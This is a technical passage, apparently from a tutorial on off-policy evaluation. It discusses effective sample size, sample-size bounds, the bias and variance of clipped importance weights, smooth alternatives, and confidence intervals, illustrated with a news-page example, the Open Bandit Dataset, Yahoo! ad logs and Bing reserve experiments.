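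*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong. Kong wanted the number of draws from the target distribution that would give the same variance as the n weighted draws, for an estimator that divides by the sum of the weights. That number depends on the rewards, but a series of approximations removes them from the formula. If nobody ever clicked on C, the variance of IPS per record would fall from 10.13 to 0.20, yet n_eff would stay at 3.8% of the log. The formula also never gives a value below 1, so it cannot show when the variance is infinite.

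A more serious weakness is that n_eff depends only on the weights in the log. Suppose 100 visits contain 90 records of A, nine of B and one of C. The weights add up to 100 and n_eff is 3.8. If the record of C is replaced with another record of A, the log no longer has any information about half of what the target policy does, but n_eff rises to 24. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) makes the general point that a large value shows only that the weights are not strongly concentrated.

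The replacement does lower the average weight, from 1 to 0.50. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* lists the average weight as a diagnostic, along with n_eff and the width of the confidence interval.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another measure, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated samples. They suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. A single log gives only one value of this ratio, not the average. The ratio also has the same weakness as n_eff, since it is 0.5 in the log with one record of C and 0.07 in the log without C.

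They give a counterexample to their own measure. The sampling distribution is uniform over N actions, while the target distribution puts slightly more than half of its probability on the last action and divides the rest equally. Every other action has a weight of exactly 1/2. Until the last action is sampled, n_eff equals n, its best possible value, and the largest share of the total weight is only 1/n. Only the average weight, 1/2 instead of 1, shows that the sample is missing part of the target distribution.

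### How large a log has to be

The variance formula gives a sample size that is sufficient for any desired precision, but it can demand far more data than accurate estimates usually need, because extremely rare weights may dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis looked for a size that is both necessary and sufficient. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = E_x [ Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x)/π0(a|x) ) ],

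which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the decisions that the target policy would make. It is zero when the policies are identical and infinite when positivity fails. Their theorem puts the required sample size at roughly exp(KL), provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the target policy.

The reason for the exponential is that a typical decision of the target policy then has a weight of about exp(KL). Taken together, such decisions turn up in the log about once in exp(KL) records, so a much smaller log will probably contain none of them. The precise statement has two halves, in which P_π is a probability under the target policy:

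- If n = exp(KL + t), the average absolute error is at most ‖r‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P_π(log w > KL + t/2) ), where ‖r‖ is the square root of the mean squared reward under the target policy.
- If n = exp(KL − t), the probability that the average weight reaches 1 − δ is at most e^(−t/2) + P_π(log w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second half is useful for off-policy evaluation because it means that you can usually detect a log that is far too small by checking the average weight. This check isn't possible in many simulations, because their weights are known only up to a constant factor.

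The rule doesn't help much with a small problem such as the news page. There KL is 2.02 and exp(KL) is 7.5, but a log of eight visits has only an 8% chance of containing C. The logarithm of the weight takes three values, −1.5, 1.2 and 3.9, which are not close to their average. The probability in the first half of the theorem stays at 0.5 until the log has more than 330 records.

The theorem is more informative when a weight is a product of many factors, as in sequential decisions. Suppose each record has 100 yes-or-no choices, and the probability of "yes" at each is 0.5 under the logging policy and 0.7 under the target policy. Then KL is 8.2 and exp(KL) is about 3,700, whereas a sample size based on variance would be about 2.8 million records. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated this case with a reward of 1 on every record, so the true value was 1. A typical record has 50 yeses and a weight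 of about 0.00016. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small in samples of up to a million, but it understated the actual error.

They also prove that checking the estimated variance is unsound in principle. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which, whatever the two distributions are, the estimated variance will very probably fall below that tolerance. Yet some problems need far more data than others. For a tolerance of 0.1, their upper bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³, so the proof does not explain failures in ordinary logs.

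*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) connects these results to the variance. It shows that if E[w²] is finite, importance sampling needs at least about E[w²] − 1 records to work for every reward function with a finite mean square. If E[w²] is infinite, the relevant minimum is exp(KL). In the news example, E[w²] − 1 is 25. This minimum is low, since n_eff/n is 1/E[w²] and a log of 25 records therefore has an effective size of about one record.

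Chatterjee and Diaconis had shown that some log sizes are too small and others large enough, but left a gap between the two. Beh, Flayac and colleagues closed it in November 2026 in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They consider a series of increasingly hard problems, in which the sample size n grows as the event of interest becomes rarer or the number of dimensions rises. They prove that the ratio of the estimate to the event's true probability p converges to 1 if and only if w/(n p) converges to zero, where w is the weight of a case drawn from the target distribution among those where the event occurs.

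In a click log, where the event is a click and p is the policy's value, that quantity is the amount one click adds to the estimate, as a fraction of the true value. Five sevenths of the target policy's clicks come from C. With 100 visits, each click on C adds 1.8 times the true value, and with 10,000 visits, each adds 1.8%. The condition therefore requires that a typical click not change the estimate noticeably. Having many clicks is necessary but not enough, because they may be on the wrong items. For example, 100 visits produce about 11 clicks on average, but nearly all of them are on A and B.

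Beh and colleagues also show that when the fluctuations of log w have no upper limit, log n must exceed KL by an amount that grows faster than the typical size of those fluctuations. With the 100 choices, that typical size is 3.9. At 3,700 records, about half of the target policy's decisions still have weights larger than the number of records. At exp(8.2 + 3.9), or about 180,000 records, about one in six do. The KL divergence therefore gives the order of magnitude of the exponent, and anyone who treats exp(KL) as enough records will collect too few.

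### Twelve million records of recommendations

The Open Bandit Dataset, a public log of which items a recommender displayed and whether users clicked, shows how large the weights can become in a working system. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,357,200 of its records. The logging policy was Thompson sampling, which chooses each item with the probability that it is the best given the clicks so far. The target policy picked uniformly among 80 items.

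Positivity held, but the largest weight was 12,500, on a record with a logging propensity of one in a million. The effective sample size was 0.16% of the log, or about 20,000 records. One click on the record with the largest weight would raise an IPS estimate of the click rate by 0.001. The weights were this large because the uniform policy shows all items equally often, while a recommender that has learned its users' tastes hardly ever shows the items it rates worst.

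Suvorikova and colleagues used this log to train a click predictor for the target policy. The predictor had one click rate for each of 36 combinations of screen position and item category. Each training step drew a random record and adjusted the matching rate using a gradient equal to the weight times the difference between the predicted rate and the outcome. The largest 0.1% of gradients accounted for 99.6% of the sum of all squared gradients. The researchers limited the gradients rather than clipping the weights.

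They chose the limit, 5, on separate training runs that used only the original log. They then measured the error on a further 1,374,327 records, collected while the site chose items at random. To focus on bad outcomes, they compared the error that 5% of the runs exceeded. After about 2.1 million steps, the length they had tuned the limit for, this error was 0.63 times as large with clipped gradients as without. After 4.2 million steps the ratio was 0.79. From 8.4 million steps on, the unclipped method had the lower error, and after 33.6 million steps the clipped error was 1.89 times the unclipped error.

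A fixed limit on the gradient changes the values to which training converges. Suppose the predicted click rate is 0.01 and a record has a weight of 100. Without a click, the gradient is 1, which is within the limit. With a click, it is −99, and the limit reduces it to −5. Clipping therefore removes most of the gradient from clicks on rarely shown items and biases the predicted rates downward. In a short run, this bias adds less error than the noise that clipping prevents, but averaging over more steps reduces only the noise.

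The longest runs drew more records than the log contains, so they reused some. The experiment therefore tested longer training on a fixed log, not training on a larger log. The best limit also depended on the length of the run. At 4.2 million steps, a limit of 10 would have given a ratio of 0.67, and much tighter limits did substantially worse than no clipping.

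## How clipping trades variance for bias

Suvorikova and colleagues clipped the gradients in their training runs. More often, analysts clip the importance weights. This greatly reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a bias that does not shrink as the log grows.

### Three forms of clipping

The word "clipping" covers three different rules.

| Form | Weight used | Weight of C in the news example |
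|---|---|---|
| Cap the weight at M | min(w, M) | 10, with M = 10 |
| Raise the propensity to a floor τ | π(a\|x) / max(π0(a\|x), τ) | 10, with τ = 0.05 |
| Discard the record if w is above M | w or 0 | 0, with M = 10 |

The floored weight equals min(w, π(a|x)/τ), so a floor is a cap whose height depends on how often the target policy takes the action. If the target policy always picks a single action in each context, π(a|x) is 1 for every record with nonzero weight, and a floor of τ is the same as a cap of 1/τ. For other policies, the floor is stricter than that cap. The news site's target policy shows C half of the time, so a floor of 0.05 limits C's weight to 0.50/0.05 = 10, while a cap of 1/τ would allow 20. A cap of M = 10 also limits C's weight to 10, and neither rule changes the weights of A and B, so the two rules give the same estimate on every log for this target policy.

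The cap and the floor can give different results for another policy. If the engineers evaluate the logging policy itself, every weight is 1 and a cap of 10 changes nothing, but the floor lowers C's weight to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. A floor changes the weight of any action whose logging probability is below it, even where the two policies agree, whereas a cap changes a weight only where they disagree strongly.

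London and Sandler (2018) use the floor in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* because their proof treats a random policy as a mixture of deterministic ones and averages the estimate over the mixture. The averaging requires the weight to be proportional to π(a|x), which is true with a floor but not with a cap.

### The bias and variance of a capped estimate

The expectation of the capped estimate follows from the same steps as the proof for IPS:

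1. E[min(w,M) r] = E_x [ Σ π0(a|x) · min(π(a|x)/π0(a|x), M) · q(x,a) ], where the sum runs over the actions with π0(a|x) above zero.
2. = E_x [ Σ_a min(π(a|x), M π0(a|x)) · q(x,a) ]. The sum can now run over all actions, because an action with zero propensity adds nothing.
3. Subtracting V(π) gives the bias, **− E_x [ Σ_a max(π(a|x) − M π0(a|x), 0) · q(x,a) ]**.

The capped estimate therefore gives each action a probability of at most M times its logging probability. With M = 10, action C, which has a logging probability of 0.01, counts with probability 0.10 instead of 0.50. C's click rate is 0.40, so losing 0.40 of its probability lowers the average estimate by 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, from 0.28 to 0.12. The bias is −0.16.

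The derivation does not use positivity, so the formula still holds when π0(a|x) is zero, where it gives the bias that IPS has from an unsupported action. Capping in effect treats a rare action as partly unsupported, and discarding treats it as wholly unsupported. If the engineers discard every record of C, the bias is −0.20, just as if the site had never shown C. Flooring propensities at τ gives a bias of −E_x [ Σ π(a|x) · (1 − π0(a|x)/τ) · q(x,a) ], where the sum is over actions whose propensity is below τ.

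For clicks, the variance per record is

Var(min(w,M) r) = E_x [ Σ_a π0(a|x) · min(w,M)² · q(x,a) ] − (E[min(w,M) r])².

In the example, the three actions contribute 0.004, 0.200 and 0.400 to the first term, and subtracting 0.12² leaves 0.59. Without the cap, C contributed 10. Since min(w,M)² is at most M times w, the variance per record never exceeds M times V(π) for rewards between 0 and 1, however small the propensities are, so the infinite variances that Ma and Wang describe cannot occur. For policy learning, *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* proves a bound on the learned policy's shortfall whose variance term depends on the clipping threshold, where an earlier result had the inverse of the smallest propensity.

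The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the estimate. It is 10.13/n for IPS and 0.0256 + 0.59/n for the capped version. The two are equal when n = (10.13 − 0.59)/0.0256, or about 373 records. With fewer records the cap gives the smaller error, and with more records IPS does. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical size of an error:

| Visits in the log | IPS | Cap at 10 | Discard above 10 |
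|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.177 | 0.205 |
| 373 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.201 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

A hundred times more data cuts the error of IPS to a tenth but hardly changes the error of the capped estimate. At 10,000 visits, the capped estimate has a standard error of 0.008, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.105 to 0.135, far below 0.28.

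The bias can also reverse a comparison between policies. The policy "always show B" is worth 0.20, less than the target policy's 0.28. With a cap of 10, the estimates average 0.18 for "always show B" and 0.12 for the target policy. IPS often picks the wrong policy when the log is short but does so less often as the log grows, whereas the capped estimator becomes more likely to pick the wrong one. Discarding is worse because it puts the target policy at 0.08, below the 0.112 that the site already earns.

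The logged data can be used to bound the bias. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows that the clipped expectation falls below the true value by at most r_max(1 − w̄), where w̄ is the average clipped weight. In the example, w̄ is 0.6, so the shortfall is at most 0.4 and the target policy's value lies between 0.12 and 0.52. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) derives a different bound, the variance of the weights divided by M − 1. For the news policies, this is 25/9, or about 2.8, which is useless because a click rate can't exceed 1. For a target policy close to the logging policy, with a weight variance of 0.1, the bound would be about 0.01.

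Clipping helps little when the weights are already moderate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared clipped and plain IPS on problems where a policy selects k candidates, each at the same cost. Caps of 50 and 10 left the average error unchanged to four decimal places. A cap of 5 raised it by 0.0005 and the 99th percentile of the errors from 0.078 to 0.085. Even in tests where the largest weights reached 50, the median change was zero. The paper still recommends clipping where nothing bounds the weights. The largest weight in the news example is also 50, but a cap helps a great deal there in a log of 100 visits, so deciding whether to clip requires knowing the size of the log as well as the limit on the weights.

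### Rewards and losses

Every form of clipping replaces some weights with smaller ones. If rewards are never negative, the clipped estimate is therefore never higher than the IPS estimate on the same log.

If the data record losses, the bias reverses direction, as it does with unsupported actions. If the engineers count a loss of 1 for every visitor who does not click, the target policy's true loss is 0.72. With a cap of 10, the weighted average loss tends to 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, which corresponds to a click rate of 0.52 and makes the policy look much better than it is.

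Converting losses to rewards before weighting therefore gives a more cautious estimate. A hospital that records complications, for example, could assign a reward of 1 to each patient without one. London and Sandler define the estimated risk as one minus the clipped average reward, which would be 0.88 in the example, so clipping raises the estimated risk. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) gets the same effect by recording a reward r as a cost of −r. In both cases the worst outcome has the value zero, so reducing its weight cannot make a policy look better.

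### Estimated propensities in advertising logs

Strehl and colleagues had a further reason to clip. They had to estimate their propensities, and even a slight error in a very small propensity can change a weight severalfold. For a policy h that picks one ad for each page, their estimator is

V̂(h) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i · 1[h(x_i) = a_i] / max(π̂(a_i|x_i), τ),

where π̂ is the estimated propensity and the bracket equals 1 if h would have picked the logged ad and 0 otherwise.

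Their Lemma 3.1 bounds the bias. Write e(x) for the largest error in any action's estimated propensity in context x, and V_h(x) for the expected reward of h's choice there. Then

E_x [ 1[π0(h(x)|x) ≥ τ] · (V_h(x) − e(x)/τ) ] ≤ E[V̂(h)] ≤ V(h) + E_x [ 1[π0(h(x)|x) ≥ τ] · e(x)/τ ].

In the proof, the expected estimate for each context x is V_h(x) times the ratio of the true propensity to max(π̂, τ).

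- If the true propensity is below τ, the ratio is below 1. The estimate may then be far too low, but it is never too high.
- If the true propensity is at least τ, raising π̂ to τ cannot move it further from the truth. The ratio then differs from 1 by at most e(x)/τ.

With exact propensities, e(x) is zero and the expected estimate never exceeds the true value, though it may be far below it. For the policy "always show C" and τ = 0.05, the lemma bounds the expected estimate between 0 and 0.40, and its actual value is 0.08. With estimated propensities, the estimate can also be too high. If an action's true propensity is 0.015, but both its estimated propensity and τ are 0.01, the estimator overstates the action's value by half. Strehl and colleagues use a similar example to show that the lemma's division by τ is unavoidable.

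Theorem 3.2 extends the result to learning. Let H be a finite set of policies, ĥ the one with the highest estimate, and h̃ the best of those whose choices always have a true propensity above τ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ĥ) ≥ V(h̃) − (2/τ) · ( √(E_x[e(x)²]) + √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ) ).

A smaller τ allows comparison with more policies but increases both error terms. The guarantee depends on the lemma's upper bound, which means a large overestimate is unlikely to cause a bad policy to be chosen.

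The theorem's guarantee is weak for advertising because the shortfall it allows is large relative to click rates, which were around 0.02 in the data. With 1,000 candidate policies, 35 million records, exact propensities and δ = 0.05, the allowed shortfall is 0.016 for τ = 0.05 and 0.078 for τ = 0.01.

The advertising test used a month of Yahoo! logs from 2008, with about 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages. Strehl and colleagues trained on 35 million events and tested on 19 million later ones. They estimated the propensities from how often each ad appeared on each page, using the training and test data together. The training data alone would have given no estimate for many test ads, and the test data alone might have left a rare page with a single ad, which every policy would then have had to pick.

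Pooling can also bias the estimate. In the paper's extreme example, one ad runs only on the first day, which supplies the training data, and another only on the second, which supplies the test data. The second ad's estimated propensity is one half, although on the test day it was 1, so the estimator doubles the logging policy's value. A policy that always picks the first ad scores zero, even if that ad is better. The paper's data averaged only about 16 views per page. An ad that appeared on a page could have an estimated propensity below 0.05 only if the page had more than 20 views, so on many pages the floor had no effect and the estimates were noisy.

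The learned policy predicted clicks from pairs of words in the page and the ad, weighting each training record by 1/max(π̂, τ). It picked the ad with the highest prediction among those that had appeared on the page. The random policy picked uniformly from the same ads. A third, naive policy predicted clicks without the weights and could pick any ad.

| Policy | τ | Estimated click rate | 95% interval |
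|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.01 | 0.0193 | 0.0187 to 0.0206 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.0154 | 0.0149 to 0.0166 |
| Learned | 0.05 | 0.0132 | 0.0129 to 0.0137 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.0111 | 0.0109 to 0.0116 |
| Naive | 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.0071 |

The two rows for the random policy differ only in the floor τ. Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the estimate by 28%, and the intervals do not overlap. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the bias from the floor.

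The learned policies are harder to compare, because τ affected their training as well as their evaluation. Strehl and colleagues cite the higher estimates at τ = 0.01 as support for their theorem, since a lower floor lets the learned policy compete with more policies. But the random policy's estimate rose too, by 39%, although that policy cannot have improved. The learned policy's estimate rose by 46%, so the change in the τ used for evaluation could account for most of the increase. Comparisons at the same τ are safer. The learned policy's estimate was 25% higher than the random policy's at τ = 0.01 and 19% higher at τ = 0.05.

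The test does not show that the learned policy would have beaten the existing system, whose click rate was 0.0213. Strehl and colleagues note that the two figures are not directly comparable, for two reasons that both suggest the learned policy's estimate is too low. The floor lowers the estimate, and the policy can pick ads that were not available at the time of the visit, which add nothing to its score. Strehl and colleagues also checked whether the naive policy scored zero because it picked good ads that the system had never shown on those pages, and found its choices implausible.

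In a second test, Strehl and colleagues compared their estimates with a known click rate. They computed this rate for a simple policy from 64.7 million events on the Yahoo! front page, where the site had picked news articles at random. To create a non-random log, they then kept only the events that matched the choices of a learning algorithm, and estimated the propensities again. The click-rate estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of τ and too low when τ was large, as the lemma predicts.

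When the floor τ was very small, the estimates were consistently too high. This happens because errors in an estimated propensity do not average out when we divide by it. Suppose the true propensity is 0.01 and its estimate is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.015. The estimated propensity is right on average, but its inverse averages 133 instead of 100. A floor limits this upward error as well as the variance.

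### Why a capped objective favours the logging policy

When an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest clipped estimate, the bias changes which policy it finds. A record whose weight is above the clipping threshold M contributes M times its reward. A small change in the policy doesn't change that contribution, so the record adds nothing to the gradient.

Suppose the engineers start training from the target policy, which shows C half of the time. Records of C have a weight of 50, which is above the cap of M = 10, so their gradient is zero. Records of A and B still push up the probabilities of A and B, and C's probability falls because the probabilities must add up to 1. This continues until C's weight reaches 10, when the policy shows C to 10% of visitors. In a long log, the capped estimate is highest for a policy that shows C to 10% and B to 90%. That policy is worth 0.22, while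 always showing C is worth 0.40.

A floor gives a different result, although it agreed with the cap for the original target policy. With τ = 0.05, the estimate values each showing of C at 0.08, a fifth of its true click rate. C then looks worse than A, and the best policy appears to be "always show B", worth 0.20. The floored estimate has a gradient everywhere, but following it lowers the probability of showing C.

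*Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 actions in which capping the weights favors the action the logging policy usually takes. Action 1 has a click rate of 0.1, and the rate falls by 0.001 with each later action. The logging policy takes action 50 with probability 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other 99. For a policy that always takes one of those 99, each matching record has a weight of 1,980. With a cap of 100, the estimate for "always take action 1" averages about 0.005. "Always take action 50" has a weight of only 1.05, so the cap doesn't affect it and its estimate averages its true value of 0.051. The capped estimates therefore rank action 50 first, even though action 1's click rate is almost twice as high.

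Plain IPS would also have been unreliable in the example, which used 50,000 records. Action 1 appears in about 25 of them and receives two or three clicks, each of which adds 0.04 to the action's IPS estimate. Staying with the logging policy is reasonable with so little data, but with a fixed cap, the learner would still do so after 50 million records.

### Smooth alternatives

Several methods reduce large weights gradually instead of cutting them off at a threshold.

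| Method | Contribution of one record | Plain IPS when |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | r · π(a\|x) / π0(a\|x)^α | α = 1 |
| Added constant | r · π(a\|x) / (π0(a\|x) + γ) | γ = 0 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | (1/λ) · log(1 + λ w r) | λ approaches 0 |

Exponential smoothing, from Aouali and colleagues, divides by π0(a|x)^α instead of π0(a|x), with α between 0 and 1. If rewards are also between 0 and 1, its absolute bias is at most the average of 1 − π0(a|x)^(1−α) over the target policy's decisions, and its variance is at most 1/n times the average of π(a|x)/π0(a|x)^(2α−1) over the same decisions. When α is 1/2 or less, the variance bound no longer divides by the propensity. The method also preserves differences between rare actions, whereas a floor of 0.05 treats propensities of 0.04 and 0.0004 alike.

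Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, study the added constant, known as implicit exploration because it resembles mixing some uniform randomness into the logging policy. Its bias has an exact formula. Since π0 · π/(π0 + γ) equals π − γ · π/(π0 + γ), the estimate falls short by γ C_γ(π), where

C_γ(π) = E_x [ Σ_a (π(a|x) / (π0(a|x) + γ)) · q(x,a) ].

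Earlier methods often subtracted a separate penalty from the estimates of poorly covered policies. Gabbianelli and colleagues show that the added constant makes this penalty unnecessary. Weighted rewards are never negative, so extreme errors in the estimate are always overestimates, which the constant limits directly. If γ = √(ln(2|Π|/δ)/n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy falls short of any candidate π by at most (2 C_γ(π) + 1) · γ.

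This guarantee requires no minimum propensity, and it weakens gradually as coverage gets worse. With 1,000 candidates, a million records and δ = 0.05, the learned policy is within 0.20 of "always show C". The theorem of Strehl and colleagues includes that policy only if τ is below 0.01, and its bound is then at least 0.46 even with exact propensities.

Sakhi and colleagues derived logarithmic smoothing by looking for the estimator with the tightest upper bound on a policy's true risk. When they used a bound based on squared weighted rewards, the best choice was to cap the product w r at 1/λ. For clicks, where the reward is 0 or 1, this is the same as capping the weight itself. For other rewards it can differ. A cap of 10 on the product doesn't change a weight of 50 on a reward of 0.1, because their product is only 5. When the bound also included all higher powers, it led to the logarithm.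 The logarithm keeps growing, so a larger weight always has a larger effect, yet the variance is at most V(π)/(λn).

*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) applies the smoothing to all the logged records together instead of to each record separately. Its estimate is (1/λ) · log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(λ w_i r_i) ), with λ < 0. When a weighted reward w_i r_i is very large, its exponential term is close to zero, so increasing that reward further barely changes the sum.

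None of these methods removes the bias. In the following comparison, each parameter is set so that a click on C counts for about 10:

| Method | Value of a click on B | Average estimate | Variance per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 3.33 | 0.28 | 10.13 |
| Cap, M = 10 | 3.33 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.266 | 2.39 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Added constant, γ = 0.04 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
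| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.65 | 1.44 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The smooth methods also shrink the weight of B, which was not causing a problem, so they have more bias here and only slightly less variance. They also do not always prevent a return to the logging policy. In the example with 100 actions, exponential smoothing ranks action 1 above action 50 on average only if α is above about 0.91.

In experiments on learning, Aouali and colleagues turned image classification into a bandit problem, in which a policy guesses an image's label and learns only whether the guess was right. Exponential smoothing clearly beat clipping here too, but each method had its own learning objective. *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the gain could have come from either the smoothing or the objective.

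*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses the same objective for every method, which separates the effect of adjusting the weights from the effect of the objective. When training optimised the theoretical bound directly, clipping, adding a constant to the propensity and exponential smoothing did about equally well. With a simpler penalty in place of the bound, exponential smoothing did somewhat better. Changing the objective while keeping the clipping made a larger difference. These experiments clipped by putting a floor on the propensity, which leaves a gradient everywhere, so they do not show how much a smooth method gains over a hard cap on the weight.

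## Choosing the clipping threshold and reporting what it hides

A threshold that works well for one log can make the estimate from another much worse. With 100 visits to the news page, a cap of 10 roughly halves the typical error of IPS, but with 10,000 visits it makes the error five times as large. Engineers therefore need a rule for setting the threshold and a way to show how much of the policy's value the clipped estimate might leave out.

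### Rules for setting the threshold

The simplest rule raises the cap as the log grows. In *Truncated Importance Sampling* (2008), Edward Ionides proposed a cap M near √n for a log of n records. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* bounds the bias by the variance of the weights divided by M − 1. With M = √n, this bound shrinks about as fast as the standard error, so neither kind of error comes to dominate.

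The following table compares this rule with the cap that minimises the true mean squared error. The engineers could compute that cap only if they knew the click rates.

| Visits | Cap of √n | Typical error | Best possible cap | Typical error | Typical error of IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.177 | 14 | 0.174 | 0.318 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.098 | 40 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.032 | 49 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

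At 2,500 visits the cap reaches 50, the largest weight, and the bias disappears. But the rule doesn't take the size of the weights into account. If the site showed C to one visitor in 10,000, the weight of C would be 5,000, and the cap would not reach it until the log had 25 million visits.

Another approach is to estimate the mean squared error at each threshold and pick the threshold with the lowest estimate. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* does this for policies that pick a single action g(x) in each context. It starts from the doubly robust estimator and drops the weighted correction wherever 1/π0(g(x)|x) is above M, which leaves only the reward model's prediction. For rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold minimises

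(share of records with 1/π0(g(x_i)|x_i) > M)² + (2/n²) Σ_i 1[g(x_i) = a_i] / π0(a_i|x_i)²,

where the sum runs over the records whose correction remains. The first term stands for bias and assumes that the reward model could be wrong by the whole reward range. The second term estimates the variance.

For the policy "always show C", 1/π0 is 100 for every visitor, so the rule either drops all the corrections or keeps them all. Dropping them gives a score of 1, and keeping them gives a score of 20,000 times the number of records of C, divided by n². If a log of 100 visits has one record of C, the score for keeping them is 2, so the rule drops them. If the log has no record of C, that score is 0, so the rule keeps the corrections, but there are none to apply. The estimate is then just the reward model's prediction for an article missing from its data, yet the estimated error is close to zero.

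Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, propose choosing the threshold by validation. The engineers train a policy with each candidate threshold on part of the log, then keep the policy with the best IPS estimate on the rest. If they set aside a quarter of a 100-visit log for validation, there is a 78% chance that quarter has no record of C, in which case the comparison doesn't account for C.

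In their experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims set M more simply, to the 90th percentile of the logged propensities divided by the 10th. This ratio doesn't depend on the target policy, and it can be unstable. On the news page, B and C together make up 10% of records on average, so the 10th percentile is 0.09 in some logs and 0.90 in others. The cap is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the estimate averages about 0.12 and 0.04 respectively.

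All these rules fail when C is missing from the log. The largest remaining weight is 3.33, so every cap above 3.33 gives the same estimate, about 0.08, and comparing caps does not reveal the bias.

### One interval for sample size and one for coverage

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* deals with this problem by reporting how much of the target policy the clipped estimate omits. Its method discards every record whose weight is at or above a limit R. V̄ is the expected value of the resulting estimate, and W̄ is the expected average of the remaining weights.

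If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the discarded actions add at most r_max times the missing weight, 1 − W̄, to the true value V:

V̄ ≤ V ≤ V̄ + r_max (1 − W̄).

With unlimited data, discarding C gives the interval [0.08, 0.58], the same as if the site had never shown C. A cap of 10 gives [0.12, 0.52], which is narrower because the estimate still includes part of C's value.

With a finite log, the engineers must estimate both V̄ and W̄. The outer interval, V̂ ± ε, covers the sampling error in the estimate V̂ of V̄. The inner interval runs from V̄ to V̄ + r_max(1 − Ŵ + ξ), where Ŵ is the average remaining weight in the log and ξ allows for its sampling error. Combining the two gives

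V̂ − ε ≤ V ≤ V̂ + r_max(1 − Ŵ + ξ) + ε.

The researchers compute ε and ξ from a normal approximation or from an empirical Bernstein bound, which holds for any distribution of bounded values:

ε = √(2 s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 r_max R ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here s² is the sample variance of the weighted rewards and δ controls the chance of error. The second term grows with R, so the method needs a limit on the weights.

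A wide outer interval means the log is too short, so the engineers should collect more data in the same way. A wide inner interval means the logging policy rarely takes some of the target policy's actions, so they should change how they collect data. With 10,000 visits and a cap of 10, the combined interval is about [0.105, 0.56] under the normal approximation. Poor coverage accounts for 0.40 of its total width of about 0.455.

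This interpretation holds only if the threshold is sensible. With a million visits and the same cap, the inner interval would still be 0.40 wide, even though the log would contain about 10,000 records of C and plain IPS would have a standard error of 0.003. The width would then be due to the cap, and collecting different data would be unnecessary.

Unlike the rules for setting the threshold, the inner interval responds when C is missing from the log. The average weight in such a log is about 0.5, so the upper limit is at least about 0.58. The method does not require positivity, so the interval remains valid even if the site has never shown C.

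The researchers set R to the fifth largest weight in the log. They report very consistent results but acknowledge that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. The rule discards exactly five records if all the weights differ, but it can discard far more when there are only a few distinct weights. In a news log of 1,000 visits, about ten records have the top weight of 50, so the rule would discard every record of C.

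### Changing ad reserves on Bing

The researchers tested the method on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which shows some ads in a prominent "mainline" position and others in a sidebar. An ad must reach a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear in the mainline. The researchers asked how higher or lower reserves would have affected the number of ads and clicks and the revenue per page, if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change.

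The researchers multiplied all the mainline reserves on each page by a random number, e^(−σ²/2 + σz), where z is a standard normal draw and σ = 0.3. These log-normal multipliers average 1, and about 95% of them lie between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks, they collected 22 million result pages. To estimate the effect of different reserves, they weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution divided by its density under the original one.

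They also ran a second group of pages, equal in size, with reserves about 18% lower. The results closely matched the estimates for all three measures. To find the effect of randomisation itself, they compared the randomised pages with a group served by the unmodified system. Randomising caused a small but statistically significant increase in mainline ads per page. Clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

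The inner intervals widened sharply once the new reserves moved outside the range the multipliers had explored. A rough calculation from the log-normal formula, with 22 million pages and a cutoff at the fifth largest weight, puts the missing weight at under 0.001% if the reserves are cut by 18%, about 0.3% if they are halved, and about a third if they fall to a quarter of their original level. The live check was therefore well inside the explored range, so it confirms that the weighting works there but hardly tests the inner interval.

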